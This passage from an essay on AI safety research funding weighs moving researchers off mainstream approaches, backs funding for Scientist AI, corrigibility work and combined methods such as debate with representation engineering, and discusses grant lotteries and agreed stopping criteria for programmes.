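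It is less clear whether researchers should also leave the mainstream. Suppose 500 people work on a mainstream approach with a 50% chance of being viable, and an independent alternative has a 5% chance. If k is 100, the best choice is to move about 100 of them to the alternative, which raises the chance of success from 49.7% to 50.7%. A gain of one percentage point matters when the harm would be catastrophic. But if k is 200, all 500 should stay where they are. The data don't show which value of k is closer to the truth, so they support a moderate expansion of independent approaches much better than moving large numbers of existing researchers.

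When funders choose what to expand, they should give independence more weight than expert rankings do. Scientist AI is a good candidate because it avoids most of the standard pipeline's failure conditions and so few people work on it. One group of 30 would test the idea better than ten separately funded groups of three. Work on whether AI systems accept correction and shutdown is a good candidate for similar reasons, although researchers on several of its small agendas might first need to agree on common problems and tools.

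Funders should also pay for tests of combined methods, such as debate paired with representation engineering, which Dung and Mai recommend. This work is valuable even if no new approach succeeds, and the usual rewards for being first do little to encourage it.

Krakovna suggested that grantmakers reject weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery, to keep one group's taste from shaping everything. A lottery would suit small exploratory grants, but it would be a poor way to choose the few programmes that grow to 30 people, which need several years of steady support. Funders of those programmes could agree at the start on what result would lead them to stop, so that they don't end a promising programme after one bad early experiment or keep funding a failed one out of loyalty.
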